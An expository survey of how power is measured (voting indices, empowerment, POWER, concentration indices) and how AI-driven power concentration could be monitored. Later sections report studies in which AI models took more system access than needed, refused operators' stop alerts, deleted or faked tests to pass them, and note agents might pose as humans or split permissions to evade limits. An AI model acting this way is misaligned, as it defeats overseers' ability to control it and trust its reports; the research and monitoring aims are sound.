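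Individual power is calculated here with an exponent ζ of 2 and no discounting. The goals are the five outcomes, so each meeting fulfils exactly one goal, as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* recommends. The scale then runs from −2.32 to 2.32 bits. A can keep the status quo with certainty. To get a particular proposal, A needs D to table it and another member to support it, which has a probability of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. A's score is log₂(1 + 4 × (3/16)²) = 0.19. D can get the status quo with probability 5/8 and any chosen proposal with probability 3/8, so its score is log₂((5/8)² + 4 × (3/8)²) = −0.07. An outsider scores −1.23, so D's negative score does not mean that it is powerless.

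### Does A or D have more power?

D scores higher on empowerment than a voter because D has more options. A voter can only pass or reject a proposal, so even a member who decided every vote alone would have only one bit of empowerment. D's score doesn't have this limit and rises with the number of proposals D can choose from.

| Number of proposals | D's empowerment | D's POWER | D's individual power | A's individual power |
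|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.563 | −0.57 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.613 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.646 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A's empowerment stays at 0.56 bits and its POWER at 0.625 however many proposals there are. D overtakes A on empowerment when there are three proposals and on the other two measures when there are six, and it still leads on all three when there are eight.

Whether this is a real gain in power depends on how much the proposals differ. If four of the eight differ from the others only in font, they add no more to D's real power than the useless switches did. The voting indices avoid this problem only because they don't depend on what the proposals contain.

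With four proposals, whether A or D has more individual power depends on the exponent ζ. When ζ is 1, D has 1.09 bits and A has 0.81. A has more once ζ exceeds about 1.65, because a higher exponent gives more weight to A's one certain outcome and less to D's four uncertain ones. A's certainty matters to someone who mainly wants to prevent bad decisions, but someone who wants a particular change has twice the chance of getting it in D's position as in A's.

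A's advantage is much clearer if the others might be hostile. A can guarantee the status quo by voting no. D can choose which of the four proposals to table but can't control whether it passes, so the most D can guarantee is that the outcome will be either that proposal or the status quo. A can guarantee that too, because the status quo is one of the two. In terms of effectivity functions, A can therefore force everything that D can and more, however many proposals there are.

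We can make the same change of assumption in POWER by replacing the average result with the worst one the others could cause. A then scores 0.5, D 0.467, and B and C 0.167 each. With eight proposals, D's score rises to 0.489, but it never reaches A's. D led under random voting because members sometimes passed its proposals by chance.

D could also be much better informed than the first table assumes. If it can predict how the members would vote on each of the four proposals, it can table its favourite among those that would pass, or one that would fail if it prefers the status quo. Its POWER then rises to 0.689 and its individual power to 0.61 bits, both above A's, although the committee's rules have not changed. This makes it seriously difficult to score an AI system from an organisation chart. Turner and colleagues' version of POWER for actors with limited knowledge can represent the difference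 in what D knows.

Individual power also depends on whom D works for. If D always tabled what A wanted, A's individual power would rise from 0.19 to 1.70 bits. If D did the same for B, B would have 0.64 bits, more than A has with its veto when D chooses at random. None of these arrangements changes anyone's Banzhaf measure.

### What a voting index misses about a proposer

D scores zero on the voting indices because the rules require it to table a proposal. If D could decline to table one, any change would need its consent, and a winning coalition in the combined game would need D, A and one other member. The Shapley-Shubik index would then give A and D 5/12 each, and B and C 1/12 each. Like Felsenthal and Machover's other combined games, this one still leaves out D's power to write the proposal.

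Lowering the threshold can also benefit D without changing any member's Banzhaf measure. If tied votes passed, a motion would need only 50 votes, so A could pass one alone, and B and C could pass one together. Proposals would then pass five times in eight, raising D's empowerment from 0.75 to 1.25 bits and its POWER to 0.69. A's individual power would fall from 0.19 to −0.30, because A would lose its veto. Coleman's measures would also change, with A's power to prevent action falling from 100 to 60 per cent and its power to initiate action rising from 60 to 100 per cent.

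Under the European Union's consultation procedure, the European Commission proposes a law but has no vote in the Council. The Council can accept the proposal by a qualified majority, but needs unanimity to amend it. *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers* (Napel and Widgrén, 2011) models this procedure with positions on a line from 0 to 1. It measures an actor's power as the probability that a small change in the actor's preferred position would change the law. The calculation used a billion random combinations of positions.

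| Voting rules | Commission, independent views | Council, same case | Commission, governments' views | Council, same case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice Treaty | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Lisbon Treaty | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The Council figures are totals for all 27 governments. In the last two columns, each Commissioner shares the views of the government that appointed them, and the Commission follows its middle member.

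The Lisbon rules made proposals easier to pass, so the Banzhaf measure rose for every government, with Germany's going from 0.03 to 0.20. Yet the governments' total influence on the content of laws hardly changed in one case and fell by nearly a third in the other, while the Commission gained in both. A government that relied on the Banzhaf measure would have thought it was gaining power when much of the gain was going to the Commission, which proposes the laws.

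The voting indices matched the model better on the division of power within the Council. If the Commission's views were independent, the Shapley-Shubik index was within one per cent of each government's share of the Council's modelled power under the Lisbon rules. If the Commission shared the governments' views, Malta's modelled share was 63 per cent lower than its index value. Napel and Widgrén also added the Commission to the voting game as an actor whose consent is usually needed, but this did not bring the indices consistently closer to their results.

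The model assumes, among other things, that every actor knows the others' positions and that all positions are equally likely. But its main lesson also applies to D. An index of votes can measure the balance of power among voters well but be a very poor measure of the balance between voters and whoever writes the proposals.

### C's one vote and central position

C has the highest betweenness because A, B and D can reach one another only through C. It also has the highest degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality, and scores highest on Bonacich's measure whether β is positive or negative. These scores would be the same if C had no votes or all of them. Abeltino and colleagues point out that centrality measures in general do not account for the thresholds at which a group gains control.

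The Myerson value, which the game theorist Roger Myerson introduced in 1977, adds a network condition to the Shapley-Shubik calculation. Members of a group can act together only if a chain of links within the group connects them. A and B have 99 votes between them, but they cannot make a deal without C. Only groups that contain both A and C can therefore win, so A and C score 1/2 each, while D and B, despite B's 49 votes, score nothing. Without the network condition, C scored 1/6.

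This result is right for a committee whose members have to negotiate before they vote. Members of the committee described here see the proposal and vote separately, so A and B can both vote yes without communicating, and the ordinary indices fit better. C's position would matter much more if C also carried D's proposals to the others and could withhold them. C would then have a veto, and the Banzhaf measure would be 1/2 each for A and C and zero for B, the same as the Myerson value.

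Actors can also change the network. If A and B opened a direct line, the Myerson value would return to 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, so A and B both have a reason to do it. In *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value*, Kishishita (2026) studied political parties that face a similar choice. Each party picks a position between 0 and 1, voters support the nearest party, and two parties can negotiate directly only if their positions are at most *d* apart.

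When four parties each try to maximise their Myerson value, the only symmetrical equilibrium has two parties at (1 − *d*)/2 and two at (1 + *d*)/2. These positions are 0.3 and 0.7 if *d* is 0.4, and 0.45 and 0.55 if *d* is 0.1. Parties that find it harder to talk across differences move closer together, because a party without links has votes but no partners. The total can also shrink. Kishishita notes that all parties score zero if none has a majority and none can talk to any other. The same would happen in the committee if C stopped passing messages and the members could act only by agreement. A researcher who treats a network as fixed may miss that its links partly result from earlier attempts to gain power.

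### Workflows and table football

Most work in organisations consists of a series of steps rather than a single committee decision. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) compares four measures of power in such workflows, with teams that include AI systems in mind. It represents each workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as steps are completed, and lists which actors can carry out each step.

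Two of the measures follow the paths through the workflow:

- **The usability index** gives an actor credit for each step the actor can carry out, divided by the number of actors who could do it.
- **The gatekeeper index** gives credit for steps that the workflow must pass through immediately before it can reach others.

The other two are the Shapley-Shubik index and the normalised Banzhaf index. A group of actors wins if its members can carry out every step on some path to the end.

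In the bottleneck test, three actors could all do the first two of three steps, but only the first actor could do the last.

| Index | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Gatekeeper | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gatekeeper index misses the bottleneck because it is at the last step, and no step follows it. The voting indices detect the bottleneck but score the other two actors as powerless, even though those actors can do two-thirds of the work. The voting scores are also the same when actor 3 can do only the first step and actor 2 only the first two.

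Another test had two parallel branches that both had to be completed. Either actor 1 or actor 2 could do the first branch, but only actor 3 could do the second. Actor 3 therefore needs one of the others, as A does in the committee, and the voting indices are the same. The Shapley-Shubik index gives actor 3 0.67 and the others 0.17 each, and the normalised Banzhaf index gives actor 3 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. The gatekeeper index again gives everyone a third.

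The larger test was a model of table football. The ball starts with a defender, moves to midfield and then to attack, and only attackers can score. The probability that a pass succeeds depends on the number of players in the next zone, and a group's value is its probability of scoring. The table gives each player's score in two formations, written as the numbers of defenders, midfielders and attackers.

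| Index | 4-4-2: defender | 4-4-2: attacker | 2-5-3: defender | 2-5-3: attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.153 | 0.056 | 0.306 | 0.037 |
| Gatekeeper | 0.125 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.052 | 0.224 | 0.165 | 0.123 |
| Banzhaf | 0.057 | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.119 |

In 4-4-2, defenders score higher than attackers on the two path-based indices and lower on the two voting indices. Marino and colleagues explain that the path-based indices measure who enables later steps, while the voting indices measure who is decisive for reaching the goal. But in 2-5-3 each defender also scores higher than each attacker on the voting indices, because only two players share the defenders' role. The three attackers together still score higher than the two defenders together, 0.37 to 0.33 on the Shapley-Shubik index. Players therefore score higher on the voting indices when fewer others share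 their role, as well as when they are closer to the goal.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the usability index treats unfinished attacks. The published scores match a calculation that averages over attacks that stop after one, two or three steps, each divided by its length. This gives the first step a weight of 0.61, the second 0.28 and the third 0.11, which favours defenders regardless of what they do. If the index counted only completed attacks, all three steps would have equal weight. Each attacker in 4-4-2 would then score 0.167 and each defender 0.083, so the usability index would rank attackers above defenders, as the voting indices do. The bottleneck would also be easier to see, with actor 1 scoring 0.56 and the others 0.22.

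The voting indices also depend on the opponent. In a 4-3-3 formation without an opposing team, each attacker has a slightly higher Shapley-Shubik score than each midfielder (0.135 to 0.126). Against another 4-3-3 team that can intercept the ball, each midfielder scores higher than each attacker (0.080 to 0.071). The usability scores do not change, because the index does not account for the chance that a pass fails.

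This sensitivity requires more computation. Every extra actor doubles the number of groups to check, and with 20 players the voting indices took tens of seconds on a laptop, compared with about one second for the path-based ones. The voting indices also need a clearly defined end state, which many real projects lack. Marino and colleagues have not yet tested any of the indices on a real organisation or compared them with people's judgements of who has power, so the study compares how the measures behave without establishing which of them is right.

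### The choices compared

The table lists the main measures and the choices a designer has to make for each. "Sensitivity" is Napel and Widgrén's comparison of the actual outcome with a shadow outcome. Most of the disagreements over A and D come from differences in the columns on goals, other actors and competence. C ranks first on betweenness because that measure counts paths instead of outcomes.

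| Measure | What counts as an outcome | Goals | Other actors | Actor's competence | Time and cost | Groups | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure | Pass or fail | None | Vote at random | Not modelled | Neither | Merge voters into a bloc | Voting rules |
| Shapley-Shubik index | Pass or fail, or a share of a prize | None | Join in random order | Not modelled | Neither | Merge voters into a bloc | Voting rules |
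| Betweenness | None, only paths | None | Use the shortest paths | Not modelled | Length of paths | Merge nodes | Map of links |
| Control energy | States of a system | Target states | Do not resist | Perfect | Deadline and energy | Choose several driver nodes | Links, strengths and dynamics |
| Effectivity function | Any set of outcomes | None | Might do anything | Best strategy, given what the actor knows | Order of moves | Scores every group directly | Possible actions and their results |
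| Sensitivity | Policies on a scale | Distribution of ideal policies | Pursue their own goals | Usually perfect | Order of moves | Treat a group as one actor | Procedure and preferences |
| Empowerment | Results that a sensor or analyst records | None | Part of the noise, or in equilibrium | Perfect use of the channel | Number of steps, sometimes energy | Treat a group as one actor | Probability of each result |
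| POWER | States | Distribution of rewards | Follow fixed policies | Perfect, unless corrected | Discount factor | Treat a group as one actor | Decision model and rewards |
| Individual power | Sets of states | List of possible goals | Modelled behaviour | Modelled, with mistakes | Discount factor | Combines people's scores | Decision model, goals and psychology |

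## Choosing measures to monitor concentrations of power

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, lists power centralisation among the five AI risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years. Anyone who wants to watch for it must first decide what would count. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe an extreme case with three components:

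- **Acquisition:** AI enables one actor or a small group to gain great power.
- **Disempowerment:** they use it to severely disempower a majority of people.
- **Entrenchment:** the new order sustains itself, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Each component needs a different measure. Acquisition raises one actor's score. Stead and Hobbs point out that in early 2026 NVIDIA's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. Disempowerment lowers other people's scores, so it requires an absolute measure. Entrenchment depends on what everyone else could still do together. Effectivity functions come closest to measuring it, because they show whether a group can force a change whatever its opponents do.

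A leader can become entrenched by no longer needing a ruling coalition. Suppose a head of state can act only with the support of at least three of five senior officials. The leader has a Banzhaf measure of 0.5 and each official has 0.19. If AI systems loyal to the leader can do the officials' work, the leader's measure rises to 1 and each official's falls to 0. An analyst can do this calculation before anyone installs the systems, while a warning could still help prevent entrenchment.

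How often to measure power depends on how quickly someone could acquire it. A country or company might build up a lead over years, but someone could also gain control of AI systems suddenly by hacking or seizing them. An annual index could track a gradual buildup but would be useless for monitoring a sudden takeover.

### Four monitoring tasks

| What to monitor | Suitable measures | Data needed | Likely error |
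|---|---|---|---|
| Formal voting bodies | Banzhaf measure, Coleman's power to prevent action | Voting rules and firm alliances | Missing the power of whoever writes the proposals |
| Companies and suppliers | Simple games of who can stop production, market shares by stage | Contracts, capacity and substitutes | Mistaking prominent companies for indispensable ones |
| AI agents inside an organisation | Groups of agents that can act without human consent, effective empowerment | Permissions, approval rules and activity logs | Treating agents as independent, missing unused access |
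| Power that users or citizens retain | Individual power, trial requests | Possible goals and success rates | Missing goals that people have given up |

Voting bodies are the easiest to monitor. Their rules are usually public, so an analyst can recalculate the scores whenever the membership or threshold changes. If someone outside the vote controls the agenda, as D did in the committee, Napel and Widgrén's sensitivity approach is more suitable.

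For companies, the important question is what customers could do if a supplier refused to deal with them, which a count of deals does not measure. Cen and colleagues also acknowledge that their supply-chain network would probably look more concentrated if they weighted companies by market share instead of by number of relationships.

For AI agents, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that organisations report a permission list showing which actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code or starting training runs, and what human approval each action needs. Organisations already have to set these permissions, so the list should be fairly easy to produce.

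But a list of separate permissions may not show what agents can do together. Suppose a software release needs agent W to write it, agent D to deploy it and a manager, H, to approve it. H has a veto and a Banzhaf measure of 1/4. If the company lets a reviewing agent, R, approve releases in H's place, H's measure falls to 1/8, and the three agents can release software without human consent. Even 1/8 overstates H's power if the agents run on the same model and R approves whatever W writes, because H's decision then never changes the outcome.

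*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses an influence graph to flag combinations of agents' permissions for review. The graph shows where one agent's permissions could affect another's actions through shared resources or messages. The method requires a catalogue of actions, a hierarchy of the organisation's resources, and rules about who can authorise what and which duties must stay separate. A flagged combination is not evidence that the agents have colluded.

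For users and citizens, individual power is the most suitable measure because it includes goals that people have given up, which the log-based lower bound of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues misses. A monitor that has only logs could supplement them with trial requests, for example by applying for the same permit every month and recording how often the application succeeds. A fall in the success rate would show that people had lost power, but not who had gained it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does not examine people's influence over one another's power, so its metric would not show who had gained it either.

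### From individual scores to one concentration figure

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index combines the actors' shares of power into one figure, but the result depends heavily on which power scores the analyst uses. In the UN Security Council, a proposal needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten rotating members.

| Power index | Permanent member's power relative to a rotating member's | Concentration | Equivalent number of equal members |
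|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | About 100 times | 0.193 | 5.2 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | About 10 times | 0.142 | 7.0 |
| Deegan-Packel | 2.5 times | 0.081 | 12.3 |

Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, warns that critics of a voting rule could choose the index that makes power look most concentrated, while supporters could choose the one that makes it look least concentrated. To avoid this, Abe derives a single measure from axioms, the sum of the squared Deegan-Packel indices.

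The Deegan-Packel index uses only minimal winning groups, which would lose if any member left. It treats these groups as equally likely and divides the credit for each one equally among its members. In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a threshold of 51, the minimal winning groups are A with B and A with C. A gets half the credit for each group, so A scores 1/2. B and C each get half the credit for only one of the two groups, so they each score 1/4.

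concentration = (1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.375

If we pick a minimal winning group at random, pick one of its members at random, and then repeat both steps, the chance of picking the same person twice is also 0.375. This chance is higher when the groups overlap more.

Abe's four axioms are:

- **Equal extremes:** a rule that requires everyone's consent is as concentrated as one that lets any member pass a proposal alone.
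- **Duplication:** two people who must agree have half the concentration of one person who decides alone.
- **Minimal groups:** only the minimal winning groups matter, so adding powerless people changes nothing.
- **Averaging:** a rule's concentration is an average over its minimal winning groups, with more weight for groups that overlap.

Only Abe's measure satisfies all four axioms, apart from a choice of scale. The sum of squared Shapley-Shubik indices satisfies all but the averaging axiom, so anyone who prefers the Shapley-Shubik index can reject that axiom and keep the rest. There is also good reason to doubt the Deegan-Packel index, because it can give a voter with more votes a lower score. In Napel's example with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, it gives the voter with 20 votes a score of 0.15 and each voter with 15 a score of 0.18. It would be better to choose an index that suits the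 kind of power in question and then keep to it, so that nobody can change the result by switching indices.

The minimal-groups axiom is a problem for anyone concerned about disempowerment, because it implies that a council of five equal members has the same concentration of power whether it governs only itself or a million people who have no vote.

Concentration can also stay the same while everyone's power falls. In Abe's example of a body with nine equal members, concentration is 1/9 under both majority rule and unanimity. But each member's Banzhaf measure is 0.27 under majority rule and only 0.004 under unanimity, about a seventieth as much. Abe leaves it to future research to measure how easily a body can reach decisions.

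The same thing could happen in a real reform. In 2005, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Security Council with 11 permanent and 14 rotating members. Abe calculates that it would be less concentrated than the present one whatever the thresholds. Suppose every permanent member had a veto and a proposal still needed four rotating members:

| | Present Council | Expanded Council |
|---|---|---|
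| Concentration (Abe's measure) | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Banzhaf measure of a permanent member | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| Banzhaf measure of a rotating member | 0.005 | 0.00002 |

Concentration falls by a third, but every existing member loses nearly all its influence over the result, because 11 vetoes make it very hard to pass anything. A monitor should therefore publish the absolute scores beside the concentration figure.

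### The AI Power Disparity Index

Votes and market shares leave out much of the influence that companies, governments and the public have over AI. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite index to track this influence. It uses the dimensions of power from Dahl's *The Concept of Power*, replacing "amount" with "degree". The table applies these dimensions to technology companies' power over a government.

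| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources that an actor can draw on | Money and expertise in AI |
| Means | Ways of using those resources | Shaping the debate about AI law |
| Scope | Behaviour that the actor can affect | Which laws the government passes |
| Degree | Change in the probability of that behaviour | How much likelier a favourable law becomes |

The index would also include what one side gives up to exert influence and what the other gives up by complying or refusing. It would start with four groups of actors: universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each group can have power over each of the others, which makes 12 relationships to score. The published results would include a profile of each group, a set of numbers for each relationship and a written report.

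Nobody has yet chosen the index's indicators or weights, or collected the data. Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Experts from all the groups that the index covers would decide which actors to include, what to measure, where to find the data and how to deal with gaps.

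The hardest part will be combining the dimensions, which may not be comparable, and the separate scores would be more informative than any total. Suppose a company scores 0.9 for bases and 0.3 for means, while a government scores 0.4 and 0.7. In a weighted average, the company ranks higher only if bases get more than about 44 per cent of the weight.

The proposed groups are also too broad to detect some concentrations. If one AI company bought all the others, the technology sector's measured power over governments might hardly change. The design allows the sector to be divided into individual companies, which would be necessary for monitoring concentration. The index measures only power over others, so it would not directly show whether people were becoming less able to achieve their own goals.

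### Testing whether models seek power

All these measures describe an actor's position. Behavioural tests instead measure what AI models do when they have a chance to gain power or when someone asks them for help gaining it.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer in an isolated test environment. Each run consisted of ten tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The models could complete every task with limited access, but they also had chances to take more access than they needed. For example, a model that was setting up remote login could add its own key and keep access to the machine.

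The researchers compared four conditions, varying whether they threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests and whether they warned it that they would look for shortcuts. With ten runs per model in each condition, there were 2,800 tasks.

An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 per cent for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correction assumes that the judge missed no cases, although the reviewers read only a sample of the tasks it had cleared. The judge can at least detect blatant cases. In a separate check, it flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and resist termination.

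The low rates depend partly on what the researchers counted. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include evading oversight and resisting termination, but they separately scored refusals to obey a security alert. The alert told models to abandon their task and included a code from their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40 per cent of runs. Claude's stated reason was that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user message and might be a trick. This is a sensible precaution against impostors, but it would be a serious problem for an operator who needed to stop the system.

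Gemini's high rate may overstate its power-seeking, because it often started later tasks in the queue without being asked, which the researchers attribute largely to hallucination. Across all models, the judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Longer deployments could therefore produce more power-seeking than this test found.

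### Testing whether models help people gain power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese. It includes 576 requests for help with changing who has power, in settings such as workplaces, markets and governments. It also includes 192 control requests that would not shift power but that models might refuse for other reasons. None of the power-shifting requests specified a method, so models could not object to the means.

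| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control request | 20.3% |

The refusal rates for the three kinds of power-shifting request followed this order in all 24 models. Models refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power when the target was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a society. They still gave some help with about three-quarters of these requests. This is not necessarily a fault, because people can compete fairly for a promotion or a contract.

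When the requester claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for power-shifting requests and rose by about 40 per cent for control requests. Martorell and colleagues note that this could give agents a reason to pose as humans. The models were also less likely to refuse when the United States or its allies would lose power than when China or its allies would, but refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

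The tests used single messages with the models' reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning reduced refusals. Martorell and colleagues say they measured bias in refusals, not its effect on power.

Neither test measures how much power a model holds. If a bank gives a model authority to move money, the model's SysAdmin score stays the same. A model with a thousand users and one with a billion could get the same PowerBench results, even though the second could affect society far more. A monitor would need to combine SysAdmin results with permission lists, and PowerBench results with data on who uses each model and for what.

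### The cost of exact voting indices

With 50 voters, checking every possible group would mean checking about 560 trillion groups for each voter. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) proved that even deciding which of two weighted voting games gives a voter more power is "PP-complete". This makes it at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, and no known method is fast for every such game.

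This result concerns the worst case, and many real voting bodies are much easier to analyze. If the weights are small whole numbers, an analyst can count how many groups reach each total number of votes without listing the groups. In the 1958 Council of Ministers, for example, there are only 18 possible totals, from 0 to 17. This method is less useful for shareholdings with very large numbers of votes, or for rules that no set of weights can express.

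Sampling is a good alternative. The analyst draws random groups of other voters and records how often the voter is critical. *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games*, from 2018, gives a formula for the sample size:

number of groups = B × ln(2/δ) / ε²

Here ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and B is an upper limit on twice the voter's Banzhaf measure plus ε. For a voter whose measure is at most 0.5, estimating it to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 37,000 groups. The formula does not depend on the number of voters.

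An error of 0.01 is far too large for a small voter with a measure of 0.001. Reducing the error to 0.0001 requires sampling about 775,000 groups, which is still easy for a computer. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the analyst instead samples random orders in which voters join. *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (2021) applies this method to the EU Council. Sampling reduces only the error in the calculation, not the error from falsely assuming that people vote independently, which was much larger in the Pirate Party's case.

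### Missing models and private deals

Empowerment, POWER and individual power all require a model of what would follow from each action, and no one has such a model for a large company or a country. Song and colleagues instead estimate empowerment from an agent's logs, but their score is an average over the situations the agent has encountered. If an agent had permission to shut down a payment system but had never used it, the score would miss that power. A list of permissions would include it, while logs can show access that the official list omits, so it makes sense to use both.

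Private agreements are harder to monitor. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to use open sources to detect loss of control over AI, suggests looking for changes in procurement databases, regulatory filings, trading records and company statements. Procurement databases would show, for example, a government department gradually sending most of its contracts to one supplier. But some of the most informative evidence is available only to people with privileged access, so a monitor that relies on public records will tend to miss the actors who are best at hiding their arrangements.

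A score should at least show how much evidence is missing. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes an index of how open AI developers are to public participation and scrutiny. The index includes a lower bound based on confirmed evidence, a score based only on known items, and the share of items that are known, or coverage. Suppose an auditor checks ten safeguards, confirms four, finds that one is absent and can't determine the other five. The lower bound is 40 per cent, the known-only score is 80 per cent and the coverage is 50 per cent. If only the 80 per cent were published, an organisation could raise its score by hiding its failures.

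### Splitting votes and gaming the score

An actor can raise its score without gaining any control. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of three voters with two votes each and a threshold of six. Each voter scores a third on both the normalised Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices. If one of them splits into two voters with one vote each, all four must now agree, so each scores a quarter and the voter who split has a combined score of half.

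Splitting can also lower a voter's score. If the threshold is five, the same split reduces the voter's total from 1/3 to 1/4 on the normalised Banzhaf index and to 1/6 on the Shapley-Shubik index. Aziz and colleagues proved that splitting in two can at most double a voter's score on either index, and that finding out whether any split would raise the score is NP-hard. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) strengthened the hardness result for the Shapley-Shubik index and extended it to the Banzhaf measure.

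This difficulty gives little protection in practice, because someone in a small voting body can try every split, and Aziz and colleagues describe efficient methods for games with small weights.

The unnormalised Banzhaf measure helps more. In the example with a threshold of six, the voter scores 1/4 before the split, and the two new voters score 1/8 each. The proof by Aziz and colleagues implies that splitting a voter in two never changes the total, but splitting a voter in three can. Suppose a sole shareholder has three votes and a proposal needs two. The shareholder scores 1. If three companies owned by the shareholder hold one vote each instead, they score 1/2 each, or 1.5 in total, although the shareholder has the same control as before. The only reliable solution is to find out who controls each voter and to score voters under common control as one bloc.

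An actor can also evade other measures by splitting what it controls among several entities. If a company with 40 per cent of a market divides its business equally between two subsidiaries, its contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index falls from 0.16 to 0.08 unless the analyst notices their common owner. Similarly, an organisation could get around a limit on each AI agent's permissions by dividing the permissions among several agents, which is why combinations of permissions matter.

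Once a score has consequences, people have a reason to improve the score instead of what it is meant to measure. Kim and colleagues mention the number of press releases as a possible sign of influence over the political agenda, but an organisation could easily change that number. The models in the SysAdmin study did something similar when they had to pass automated tests. GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns trying to configure a server and then deleted the test script. GPT-5 Mini could not build a database program, so it read the test and wrote a fake program that produced the expected answers.

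Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate of such gaming and never opened the test files. Azarm and colleagues attribute this mainly to its tendency to give up early, and it completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks. The result therefore gives only limited support for keeping part of any audit secret, such as which trial requests a monitor will send. Secrecy also has a drawback when the subject is power, because outsiders cannot check a monitor whose methods they do not know. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and past test cases, but not the next ones.
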